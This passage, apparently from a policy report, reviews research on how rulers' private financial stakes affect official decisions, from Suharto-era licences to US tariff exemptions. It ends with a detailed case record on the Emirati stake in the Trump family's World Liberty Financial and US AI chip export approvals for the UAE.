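Evidence from timing is usually weak for a single licence, but it is stronger here because Andersen and his colleagues studied many payments and could compare havens with ordinary banking centres. They also checked that wars, natural disasters and financial crises didn't explain the pattern, and that it held when they used aid the World Bank had promised in advance. The banking data don't identify the account owners, so some of the money may have belonged to officials and some to contractors who earned it legally. An investigator looking at one family and a few chip licences has neither as many events nor as convenient a comparison.

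Stolen money is of limited use to a ruler who can't move or spend it safely. *The Rise of Kleptocracy*, a 2018 essay by Alexander Cooley, John Heathershaw and Jason Sharman, describes how others help rulers do this. Someone sets up a shell company, which has no real business and hides its owner's name. A bank opens an account for the company, and lawyers and estate agents help it buy property in London or New York. Public-relations firms and gifts to charities or universities then help the ruler's family appear respectable. Much of this work is legal, and professionals in rich democracies do a lot of it. The essay therefore argues against treating kleptocracy as a domestic problem of badly governed countries.

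Sharman had already tested one step with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails asking firms in 182 countries to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for the identity documents that international rules require. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

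The same system can be used to buy influence as well as to move stolen money. Adeel Malik, writing in the newsletter *Democracy and Autocracy*, argued that Arab Gulf regimes recycle their wealth abroad to buy political acquiescence. Gulf funds also invest abroad to earn a return, so a Gulf investment isn't in itself evidence of an attempt to buy influence.

Since 2025, scholars have begun to apply similar ideas to the United States. Older accounts describe American banks and law firms helping foreign rulers, while Goddard and Newman's account of neo-royalism describes foreign governments and companies paying tribute to an American ruling clique. American policy on foreign kleptocracy changed at about the same time. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Justice Department team that pursued the assets of corrupt foreign officials, so that its lawyers could work on drug cartels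 and international gangs. In March the Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners to the government, saying the rule burdened small businesses. Those reasons may be sincere, but both changes make it harder to trace who is behind an American company.

The standard methods for studying kleptocracy may miss the kind of entanglement that matters for chips. If Osk's fund openly buys shares in the daughter's company, the money reaches the family through an ordinary investment that newspapers report the same day. Researchers who search tax havens for shell companies and secret accounts could find nothing. They would have to ask whether the fund paid a fair price and what else it wanted from the government.

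### Do the findings apply to elected leaders?

Most research on the consequences of personalism is about autocracies, so applying it to an American president requires an extra argument. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright made one in *Politico* when their book came out, writing that democracy is most at risk where leaders have disproportionate influence over their parties, "as is now the case in the Republican Party" (quoted in Political Wire). In a 2026 interview, *Erica Frantz says Personalist Parties are Democracy's Latest Threat*, Frantz described traditional parties with a programme as a critical guardrail for democracy.

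Way and Weeks provide some indirect support for the idea that an elected leader whom nobody can refuse might behave somewhat like a personalist dictator. In their data, personalist regimes were more likely than other regimes to seek nuclear weapons, but other autocracies were not significantly more likely to do so than democracies. This may mean that a lack of constraints on the leader matters more than a lack of elections. But Way and Weeks classed every democracy as non-personalist, however dominant its leader, so their study doesn't test the idea directly.

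The Republican Party is also an ambiguous case under the measure. Donald Trump did not found the party, which dates from 1854, but he had never held public office before he became president in 2017, and the measure includes such experience. Personalist parties do not always bring down a country's institutions. Frantz discussed cases from El Salvador to France, according to the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast*. Emmanuel Macron created his own party a year before he won the French presidency, and voters later took away its parliamentary majority.

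The findings may not carry over to democracies, which have sources of stability besides the ruling party. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that the way democracies select leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course, so their foreign policies tend to be more consistent. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, applies the argument to the United States, which had recently gone from Obama to Trump to Biden. Critics who see the United States as personalist may be looking at the most dramatic decisions and overlooking the many alliances and agreements that continued.

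Both sides could be right about different areas of policy. A president needs the Senate's consent for a treaty and both houses of Congress for a budget, but can loosen chip controls within a day without persuading Congress. The policymaking rules that Leeds and Mattes credit with keeping democracies consistent are therefore much weaker for chip controls. Elections still matter, but few voters choose a president based on chip licences. This makes evidence about weakly constrained rulers more relevant to American chip controls than to American foreign policy as a whole, although the president, unlike the personalist dictators in the nuclear data, still faces elections, a free press and courts.

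## Studies of individual officials: what private stakes do to decisions

The cross-country studies mostly measure how free a leader is to act. To learn whether a private stake changes what the leader does, researchers have to compare firms tied to an official with similar firms that are not, or officials who won power with rivals who narrowly lost. Economists and political scientists have made many such comparisons, mainly among legislators and companies. The closest studies of a head of state come from Indonesia.

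### The Suharto family's firms

President Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades, and his children owned large businesses. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) used news of his health to measure how much such businesses benefited from his being in office. Rumours that he was ill should hurt companies that depended on his favours more than companies that succeeded through efficiency.

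The Castle Group, a consulting firm in Jakarta, scored Indonesia's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 for their dependence on political connections, and gave the groups of Suharto's children a 5. Fisman followed 79 listed companies from these groups through six episodes of rumours about Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. In all six, the shares of the more dependent companies did worse. The gap was wider when the whole market fell further, and Fisman took the size of the market's fall as a sign of how seriously investors treated the rumour.

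A rumour only makes a president's departure more likely, so these falls understate what the connections were worth. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20 per cent. Extending his results to a drop of that size, he estimated that the most dependent companies would lose about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent, but warned that this went far beyond his data. The basic pattern held up when he checked whether dependent companies simply reacted more to any bad news, as their shares didn't fall further than others in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997.

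Fisman could not use Suharto's actual fall in May 1998, because it came amid riots, a currency collapse and an international bailout. A later World Bank working paper, *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, found that connected firms lost substantial market share after he resigned. Sudden deaths of politicians have also cut the share prices of connected companies, especially family-dominated ones, according to Vanderbilt University's *Firms can lose big when politicians die unexpectedly* (2009).

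Fisman used share prices to measure what investors believed about favours, and observed no government decisions. Mobarak and Purbasari (2005) studied the favours directly in *Political Trade Protection in Developing Countries*. In 1991 the Indonesian government began giving private firms licences to import certain restricted goods. Applicants usually filled in a two-page form, and the government decided at its own discretion. Only 340 of the 22,386 manufacturing firms in the data held a licence.

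To find firms connected to Suharto, Mobarak and Purbasari identified 29 listed companies whose shares fell significantly on days of bad news about his health. They then traced the other companies in the business groups of the people who ran those 29. Testing 285 companies this way would flag about seven by chance, so the broad group probably includes some firms with no real tie to Suharto. Mobarak and Purbasari therefore repeated the analysis with narrower definitions based on his family.

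| Definition of a connected firm | Extra chance of holding a licence |
| --- | --- |
| Traced from share prices and shared management | 5.8 percentage points |
| Suharto relative on the board | 8.9 points |
| Part of a business group belonging to the family | 3.8 points |
| Belongs to a blood relative of Suharto | 4.8 points |

About 3.5 per cent of firms in the relevant industries had a licence, so firms in the family's own groups were roughly twice as likely as others to hold one. Simpler statistical models gave much larger effects for the broad group, between 13 and 21 percentage points.

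The narrow definitions help answer the objection that firms needing import licences recruited a Suharto to their boards, since nobody can become the president's blood relative to get a licence. Most of the relationships also predated the licences. Mobarak and Purbasari found no sign that more productive firms were more likely to get a licence, or that industries with connected firms had higher tariffs. A tariff is public and helps every producer in an industry, whereas a licence can help a single firm.

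The main weakness is that the licence records date from 2000, two years after Suharto resigned. Some family firms may have lost licences by then, which would make the estimates too low. The family's companies may also have been better than others at importing, for reasons the manufacturing survey didn't record.

Tunisia under President Ben Ali shows a similar pattern, with weaker evidence of cause. After his fall, the state confiscated 220 firms from his extended family. They had provided less than 1 per cent of jobs but earned 21 per cent of all private-sector profits in 2010, according to the World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora, 2014). Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora found the data consistent with the family abusing rules on who could enter a market. But they also found that the relatives had partly gone into sectors that were already the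 most profitable, and they said that causality was hard to establish.

### Candidates who narrowly won

Close elections provide a cleaner comparison, because a candidate who narrowly wins is probably much like one who narrowly loses, so a later difference in their fortunes is likely to come from holding office. Szakonyi (2017), in *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, applied this idea to 2,703 Russian firms, comparing those whose directors won seats in regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013 with those whose directors lost. A connection to a winner raised a firm's revenue by 60 per cent and its profitability by 15 per cent over a term.

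These effects are large, and because the contests were close, they are hard to explain by better managers winning more often. They apply most directly to narrow winners in regional politics, who may behave differently from a president with a safe majority. Revenue is also only indirect evidence about decisions, since it shows that holding office paid but not that any particular rule or contract would have been different.

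India requires election candidates to publish their assets. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these declarations to compare state politicians who won with the runners-up. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and the difference also held in close elections. Over a five-year term, that would leave a winner roughly a sixth to a quarter richer than an otherwise similar loser. The gap was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers, who have more favours to give than ordinary legislators.

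Politicians fill in these declarations themselves and have reasons to leave things out, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Measuring growth also takes two declarations, so the comparison excludes candidates who lost once and never stood again. If those candidates had been getting rich in business, the estimate would be too high.

Indian legislators also seem to influence decisions that are formally up to other officials. Lehne et al. (2017) found evidence of preferential treatment in a rural road-building programme, although state legislators had no official role in awarding the contracts and the bidding rules should have kept politics out. The licensing officer in the Varran case does something similar by moving Osk's file to the top of the pile.

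### Shareholdings in the US Congress

Courts won't enforce a deal between a company and a politician to exchange favours. Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, tested whether share ownership solves this problem. A legislator who owns part of a company loses money if it does badly, so the company can be more confident that the legislator will keep helping.

Members of Congress held more shares in companies that contributed to their campaigns than in companies that didn't. Where this link was stronger, the companies received more government contracts. When members sold their shares, the companies stopped contributing to them and lost future contracts. Comparing the same company before and after a sale rules out many differences between firms as explanations. But a legislator may sell because he has heard that a company is about to lose its contracts, in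 which case the expected loss would have led to the sale.

Two widely cited studies reported that members of Congress make unusually good investments. In *Capitol Losses*, Eggers and Hainmueller reinterpreted the evidence for 1985 to 2001, added trades from 2004 to 2008, and found no such advantage in either period. The average member would have earned 2 to 3 per cent a year more in a passive index fund. Their second paper, *Political Capital* (2014), found that members' holdings in companies with which they had political ties, particularly local ones, generally did better than their other investments, which accounted for the poor overall results.

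The null result also holds in *Capital in the Capitol*, which covers every member of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023 and finds that on average their portfolios trailed the market or at best matched it.

*Captain Gains on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compared legislators who rose to leadership posts, such as Speaker of the House, with similar colleagues. Before promotion, the future leaders invested about as well as those colleagues, but afterwards they beat them by 47 percentage points a year. Their returns were higher when their party controlled the chamber. They sold shares ahead of regulatory action and bought shares in companies that went on to receive more government contracts. A study of the average member could easily miss this because power over the agenda is concentrated among a few members. But only 20 leaders traded both before and after promotion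 (Fortune, 2025), so a few very successful investors could account for much of the gap.

All the studies of trading share a limitation for the question of public commitments, which is that returns, good or bad, are weak evidence of whether a stake changed a decision. A legislator can profit by trading on a decision that would have happened anyway, which is unfair to other investors but leaves policy unchanged. A legislator can also lose money on a company while voting to protect it. The same limitation applies to the thousands of share trades in the US president's accounts in early 2026, over which outside institutions have sole authority, a spokesperson told NOTUS (2026).

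### Tariff exemptions

The American programme that most resembles chip licensing began in 2018, when the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers ask for exemptions. The Office of the US Trade Representative, part of the executive branch, decided each request without a vote in Congress. The stated criteria were broad, including whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests and whether the product was available elsewhere.

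Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 per cent. They measured each company's political spending in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so nobody could have donated to win an exemption. Donations to Republicans that were one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher, relative to company size, went with a 3.9-point higher chance of approval. The same difference in donations to Democrats went with a 3.4-point lower chance. More spending on lobbying went with a 2.2-point higher chance.

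The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most telling result. Lobbying might help a company honestly, by informing officials about its products, but it is hard to see how a donation to the other party weakens a company's case. The donation results held when Fotak and colleagues controlled for state, industry and the number of jobs at stake. Requests that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed, so political favour distorted the system without replacing it. The researchers estimated that about 928 requests would have succeeded without any political spending, compared with the 1,022 that did succeed.

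As a check, Fotak and colleagues ran the same analysis on exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of the same year. The Commerce Department handled those requests, published them, invited objections and was overseen by an inspector general. Donations and lobbying made no difference to the outcome. The researchers credit the greater oversight and transparency, and they may be right, but the department approved nearly 89 per cent of the 14,671 requests they studied, so there was much less room for favouritism to affect the outcome.

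Chip licences share some features with both systems, since the Commerce Department runs them too, but they get much less outside review. A chip licence can also be a more targeted favour than a tariff exemption, which applied to every importer of the product.

The study measures donations to parties, not money that reached an official's family. Its one test of a closer tie to the president, gifts to his inauguration, found no advantage, although companies that hired lobbyists with past or future jobs in the administration did better. The researchers noted in a Cato Institute brief that their findings cover a single administration. In February 2026, two senior Senate Democrats alleged that the second Trump administration was giving tariff relief to politically connected companies, Aspan (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump grants tariff breaks to ‘politically connected’ companies, Senate Democrats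 say*. This is only an allegation, and large importers might also win relief because tariffs on their products would raise prices for millions of customers.

### Bias without intent

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving bias, which can sway even an official who is trying to be fair. In one, people decided what would be fair pay for someone who had worked ten hours when another person had received $25 for seven. The average answer was $35.24 among people who imagined they had worked the ten hours and $30.29 among those who imagined they had worked the seven.

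Babcock, Loewenstein and their co-authors ran a more realistic test using a lawsuit between a motorcyclist and a car driver. They randomly assigned people to either side and gave everyone the same case file. Each person predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle with the other side. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards than those playing the driver, despite the bonus. When people learned which side they were on only after reading the file, their predictions were closer together and far fewer pairs failed to settle. This suggests that the bias arises mainly while people read the evidence, when those who already have a side give more weight to the facts that help it.

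Professional negotiators show a similar pattern. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania listed nearby districts for comparing salaries, the unions tended to list better-paid ones. Negotiators may choose these lists as a tactic, without believing the districts are the right comparison, so this is weaker evidence of sincere bias than the experiment.

The laboratory subjects were mostly students playing for small sums and judging fairness, whereas a president deciding on chips judges danger and has expert advice. But forecasts about chips vary so widely that a president could easily read them selectively. Judging by the experiments, it would help if someone with no stake weighed the forecasts first. Other experiments have tested whether telling the public about the stake also helps.

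### From many officials to one leader

Very little of this evidence concerns the leader of a democracy. Szakonyi (2020), in *Politics for Profit*, notes that many heads of state and about a third of members of parliament come directly from business, yet researchers know little about what they do in government. There are thousands of legislators and they often win narrowly, so researchers can compare winners with losers. A country has only one leader at a time, and two presidents who differ in their investments also differ in party, advisers and circumstances, which makes the effect of the investments hard to isolate.

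Two studies come closer to the case of a head of state, but their findings differ. David Schoenherr's work on South Korea, as summarised by Fotak and colleagues, found that a newly elected president appointed members of his own networks to run state-owned companies, which then gave contracts to firms in those networks on uncommercial terms. Schoenherr put the cost at 0.41 per cent of the country's output. These ties were based on acquaintance, not shareholdings. Fisman and several co-authors applied the method from Fisman's Indonesian study to Dick Cheney, the US vice president from 2001 to 2009, whose heart trouble produced similar health news. They found that corporate ties to Cheney had no measurable value. American institutions may have limited what firms could gain from such ties, although the president has far more power than the vice president.

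Researchers could get around the shortage of leaders by studying many decisions by one government, as in the Indonesian licence study. For chip licences, the small number of cases would be a serious obstacle. If buyers with no ties to the president's family succeeded 50 per cent of the time and connected buyers 70 per cent of the time, a researcher would need about 90 applications of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But only a handful of foreign governments have both a large appetite for advanced chips and private dealings with a leader's family.

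Even a reliable average effect would not show whether a connection explained a particular decision. Firms in the Suharto family's groups were about twice as likely as others to hold an import licence, so they would probably have received about half of their licences without the family connection. For an American company that gave one standard deviation more than average to Republicans, the estimated chance of a tariff exemption rose from 14.6 to about 18.5 per cent, so roughly one in five of its approvals would be due to the extra donations. Even in Suharto's Indonesia, knowing only that a connected company had received an approval would not show that the connection was probably the reason.

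These proportions can't be assumed to hold for chips. A family stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars is a stronger incentive than a campaign donation, but a dangerous chip sale also harms the public more than a tariff exemption and attracts more attention. Favour is still likely to appear mostly in discretionary decisions about particular firms, and more often where nobody outside the leader's control examines them. For a single licence, the staff's recommendation may be the best evidence of what would have happened without the stake. If the licensing staff recommended refusal and the president's office overruled them without giving a reason, approval was unlikely on the merits, and the stake is a much more plausible explanation. If the staff had already recommended approval, the stake explains very little.

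## Case record: the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial and the chip exports

The real case closest to Varra and Osk is Donald Trump's relationship with the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, investors backed by a senior Emirati official agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had launched a few months earlier. The Emirati government wanted large numbers of American AI chips, and over the next eighteen months it got much easier access to them.

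The official is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is a brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser, and he chairs its sovereign wealth fund and its main AI company, G42, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. American officials would have talked to Tahnoon about chips whether or not he had invested with the president's family, so a record of such meetings would prove little.

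| Date | Private dealings | US government decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 January 2025 | A company backed by Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500m | |
| 31 March 2025 | | A Treasury-led committee approves G42's investment in the chip maker Cerebras |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX, a fund Tahnoon chairs, will use its stablecoin for a $2bn investment | |
| 13 May 2025 | | Commerce stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule |
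| Mid-May 2025 | | The US and the UAE agree a framework on AI and chips |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce authorises the sale of 35,000 Nvidia chips to G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49% stake | |
| 10 July 2026 | | BIS eases controls on the UAE and promises MGX favourable reviews |
| August 2026 | The Journal reports that Tahnoon and co-investors hold 49% of World Liberty's planned bank | |

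Several of the dates for government actions come from *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats' staff. It mostly cites the Journal, the New York Times, Reuters and Bloomberg, so readers can check its facts, but its framing needs more care. The report counts ten policy actions as benefiting the UAE. Two of these concern the crypto exchange Binance: regulators dropped a lawsuit against it in May 2025, and Trump pardoned its founder that October. But the report describes Binance as headquartered in the UAE only as of December 2025, after both actions. Another of the ten is G42's announcement about itself. The report also lists no decisions that went against the UAE, so the count can't show whether the UAE did better than other countries.

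### The private deals

The Journal based its account on company documents and people familiar with the deal, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the family four days before the inauguration. The buyers would pay half of the $500m up front, including $187m to Trump family entities. At least $31m would go to entities affiliated with the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy.

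World Liberty confirmed the transaction, as Weiss (2026) reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto company*, and Trump has since agreed in an interview that he co-owns the firm. The entanglement is therefore not in dispute, but the account of how the money was divided relies on the Journal's reporting.

David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty, defended the deal as ordinary fundraising by a private company. But if the Journal's figures are right, about 87 per cent of the first payment went to the two founding families, so the payment mainly bought part of the owners' existing stake. Such sales are common and legal. The buyers still had $250m to pay when they signed, four days before Trump took office, so his family had a reason to stay on good terms with them while it waited for the second payment.

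The price implies that the whole company was worth about $1.02bn. Weiss noted that World Liberty's only product at launch was a cryptocurrency, which it sold to investors for $550m. A *Forbes* article argued that the deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis. However, a company that belonged to the incoming president's family was likely to attract customers once he was in office. By January 2026 World Liberty had produced at least $1bn in wealth for the Trumps, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Senate staff. An investor who foresaw this might have paid $500m without caring about chips. That investor would still profit from the presidency, but would not need any particular decision from the president.

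Shortly after Trump named Witkoff as envoy in November 2024, Witkoff attended a crypto conference in the UAE and met Tahnoon, according to the Senate staff. About a week after the trip, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were set up, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, and they were later used to buy the World Liberty stake. The timing suggests that the investment grew out of the meeting, but there is no public account of whether anyone there mentioned chips.

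Senior figures at G42, the company that wanted chips, were involved in both the deal and the oversight of World Liberty, the president's family firm. Weiss reported that two of Tahnoon's lieutenants who signed the contract hold top positions at G42. The Senate staff, citing the Journal, add that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board, and that another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his G42 job.

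MGX's use of the stablecoin was a separate source of income. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds dollars or safe assets in reserve and usually keeps the interest for as long as people hold the coins. World Liberty launched its stablecoin, USD1, in March 2025. When MGX used USD1 to invest $2bn in Binance, the value of the coins in circulation rose from $127m to more than $2.1bn. Binance still held more than $2bn of them in July. Bloomberg calculated that even a 4 per cent return on that sum would produce $80m a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30m.

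Binance had its own reasons to help World Liberty, since Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, later sought and received a presidential pardon. Binance may therefore have influenced the choice of USD1 as much as MGX did. Accounts of MGX's ownership differ. The Senate staff write that Tahnoon owns and controls it, whereas ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) describes it as a state-backed investment firm. If the state owns it, the $2bn was probably public money.

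The entanglement widened in 2026, when World Liberty sought a licence to run a national trust bank. Tahnoon and his co-investors hold 49 per cent of the holding company, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). This matches the original stake, so they may not have put in any new money.

Unlike the Varran daughter's data-centre company, World Liberty doesn't use AI chips, so a chip approval does not directly raise its value. The Trump family would gain only if the Emiratis responded to American policy, for example by investing more or keeping their money in USD1. The incentive therefore depends on what each side expects from the other, and a bargain would require some understanding between them.

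### What the US government gave

The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could have bought chips without limit, countries of concern could not have bought them, and a middle group, including the UAE, would have faced caps. The Senate staff correctly list the end of the rule as a benefit to the UAE. But Commerce dropped the planned caps for every country in the middle group at the same time, including India, Israel and Poland, and nobody has reported that any of those governments bought into World Liberty. The decision can be explained without a desire to please Tahnoon.

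The committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks approved G42's investment in Cerebras ten weeks after Trump took office. Its review had delayed Cerebras's plans to list its shares in October 2024, before the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial existed. It isn't clear whether anybody hurried the approval.

The May 2025 framework was specific to the UAE. Accounts differ on whether its 500,000 chips were a total or an annual allowance, but the annual reading is the right one. The Senate staff give no period for the 500,000, yet they put G42's 20 per cent share at 100,000 chips a year, which implies 500,000 a year overall. They also describe millions of chips over five years, which fits the 2.5 million that this rate would produce. The 500,000 was a ceiling in a preliminary agreement, and most of the chips were meant for American companies operating in the UAE. In June,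 Reuters reported that the deal for the data-centre campus was still far from final.

Commerce gave G42 itself its first large approval on 19 November 2025, six months after the framework. It authorised the company to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of G42's share for one year. The delay counts somewhat against the claim that G42's chairman had bought a favour, although negotiations over security conditions could have delayed a corrupt approval as easily as an honest one.

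The July 2026 rule went further by letting G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to the Federal Register. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep this status. UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, got the same access with no end date. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, whereas G42's earlier approval was for 35,000. BIS expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but that figure is a poor measure of trade volume because a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips.

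BIS kept some controls. Other companies in the UAE still need licences, and so does anyone who exports to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. Companies apply to BIS to join the approved list. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, then decides within 30 days. The president can dismiss all three, so their involvement would do little to stop a decision the president wanted.

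MGX is not on the approved list, and the approval for government agencies excludes state-owned companies. Instead, BIS wrote in the rule's explanatory text that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. MGX still needs licences, but no other Emirati company received this promise, and BIS gave no reason for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, responded to the sentence by demanding testimony from the commerce secretary.

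There is a plausible innocent reason for singling out MGX, which is one of the largest foreign investors in American AI. It joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a data-centre fund in September 2024, before Trump's election, and in January 2025 it became an early backer of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. Since the UAE had promised to match its own data centres with investment in the United States, MGX would be an obvious company to favour. BIS could easily have given this reason but did not, so the promise to MGX is the part of the record that general policy explains least well.

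### Official reasons and denials

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave four main reasons for the July rule: the UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, it helped the United States in the war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury, which began in February 2026), it has promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, and it has reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Press coverage largely accepted the military explanation, as in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI chips*. Sales to the UAE also bring revenue to American technology companies, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

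Some of these reasons are stronger than others. President Biden's administration granted the UAE its defence status in September 2024, so that part of the relationship predates the stake. The war can explain why BIS acted in July 2026, and it fits the changes that made drones, missile technology and military equipment easier to export. It can't explain the May 2025 framework or the approval that November, because both came before the war. For chips, BIS relied on the framework. BIS also valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1tn. That figure probably includes promised investment, because in 2025 the UAE announced $1.4tn of future investment.

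Trump has denied knowing about the Emirati stake. "I don't know about it," he told reporters on 2 February 2026, adding that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). When an interviewer asked him in November about the Emirati investors in World Liberty, he said, "I know nothing about it," as Rumpf (2026) reported in *60 Minutes’ Ross Douthat Grills Trump on His Net Worth*. He also said he spent almost no time on his wealth and that a son looked after it.

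If Trump did not know of the stake in 2025, he could not have traded chips for it that year. But he must have known of it by the time of the July 2026 rule, because reporters had asked him about the deal in the Oval Office five months earlier. He may still have played no part in writing the rule.

Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that "There are no conflicts of interest." Her denial is wrong under the OECD definition, because Trump still co-owns the company and benefits when it does well, whoever runs it. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said more narrowly that Trump has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities. That could be true without removing the conflict, because a president who leaves every business decision to his sons can still make government decisions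 that please their business partners.

Warrington also said that Witkoff takes no part in official matters that could affect his financial interests. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was not involved in the G42 negotiations but that officials briefed him on them. World Liberty's spokesman called any connection between the deal and the chip decisions "100% false". He can speak for the company but is unlikely to know all of the government officials' reasons. The White House and the company were still denying any conflict of interest on 26 November 2026, when a Democratic lawmaker questioned the timing again, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

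### G42 and China

In the model of the president's decision, a payment changes the outcome only when the licence is harmful. For G42, the main potential harm is that China could get the chips or access to them.

In November 2023, before Trump returned to office, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were worried about G42's work with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the Chinese genomics company BGI, both of which the US government had blacklisted. Peng Xiao had earlier run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. The Senate staff write that officials considered adding G42 to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. When Tahnoon asked the Biden White House for chips, officials worried that China might use Emirati data centres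 to develop weapons.

In the most serious allegation, the Senate staff write that intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that improved Chinese missiles. Their source is an October 2025 article in the *Financial Times*, whose headline attributes the finding to Biden's spies but calls the technology Emirati. Help for Chinese missiles would be alarming in either case, but only a leak of American technology would show that G42 had broken the kind of promise the chip agreement depends on.

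G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments to get American technology. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, was taking over its China fund. Critics see this as leaving the investments under effectively the same control. The Biden administration nevertheless worked with G42 under conditions. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5bn in the company under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported. The Trump administration therefore continued the policy of engagement, but on a far larger scale and with fewer case-by-case reviews.

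BIS says it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities to catch smugglers. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate. Al Kaissi has an obvious interest in the rule. Neither government has published inspection results that would let outsiders judge whether the safeguards work, so informed people can disagree about whether the rule harmed the United States at all.

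### Did other countries get the same?

If the 49 per cent stake bought special treatment, the UAE should have done better than similar countries that did not invest. Saudi Arabia is the obvious comparison because it is also a rich Gulf monarchy that buys American weapons, trades heavily with China and wants to become a centre for AI. On the day Commerce approved 35,000 chips for G42, it approved up to the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on similar security and reporting conditions. Nobody has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. This is the best evidence that G42 would have got its November approval without the Emirati stake.

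The comparison is flawed because Saudi Arabia also has business ties to the Trump family. In 2021 its sovereign wealth fund committed $2bn to Affinity Partners, the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Dar Global, the international arm of a Saudi property developer, pays to use the Trump name on projects that include a tower in Jeddah. The administration might therefore have treated the two countries equally because it wanted to tie the Gulf states to American technology, or because both had paid.

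A Gulf state without such ties is hard to find for comparison. Qatar, the other obvious candidate, has a state-owned developer that is a partner in a Trump-branded golf project. Indonesia provides some evidence against a simple link between business ties and chips. It has a Trump-branded golf resort, but BIS imposed new licence requirements on chips going there in November 2026. However, a resort licensing deal is worth much less than $500m, and Indonesia has no comparable agreement with Washington about guarding chips.

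The July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE, so the equal treatment of November 2025 did not last. The war may explain the change. Settling the matter would require comparing the UAE with a country that gave similar military help and had similar problems with China, but whose officials had no private dealings with the Trumps, and there may be no such country.

### What would prove a link

Direct proof could be a message or witness account showing that the two sides discussed chips while they negotiated the stake in December 2024 and January 2025. A licensing file might show that BIS staff recommended refusing G42 a license and that the White House overruled them without giving a security reason. Officials might also testify that someone told them to help the Emiratis because of the family's business.

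None of this has appeared in public. The New York Times investigated the chip agreement and the USD1 deal in September 2025 and found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other, but its reporters did not then know that Tahnoon's side owned 49 per cent of World Liberty. The lack of proof is also less reassuring than it would be for a public spending decision, because federal law generally keeps export licence applications confidential and the people who negotiated the stake have strong reasons not to release their messages.

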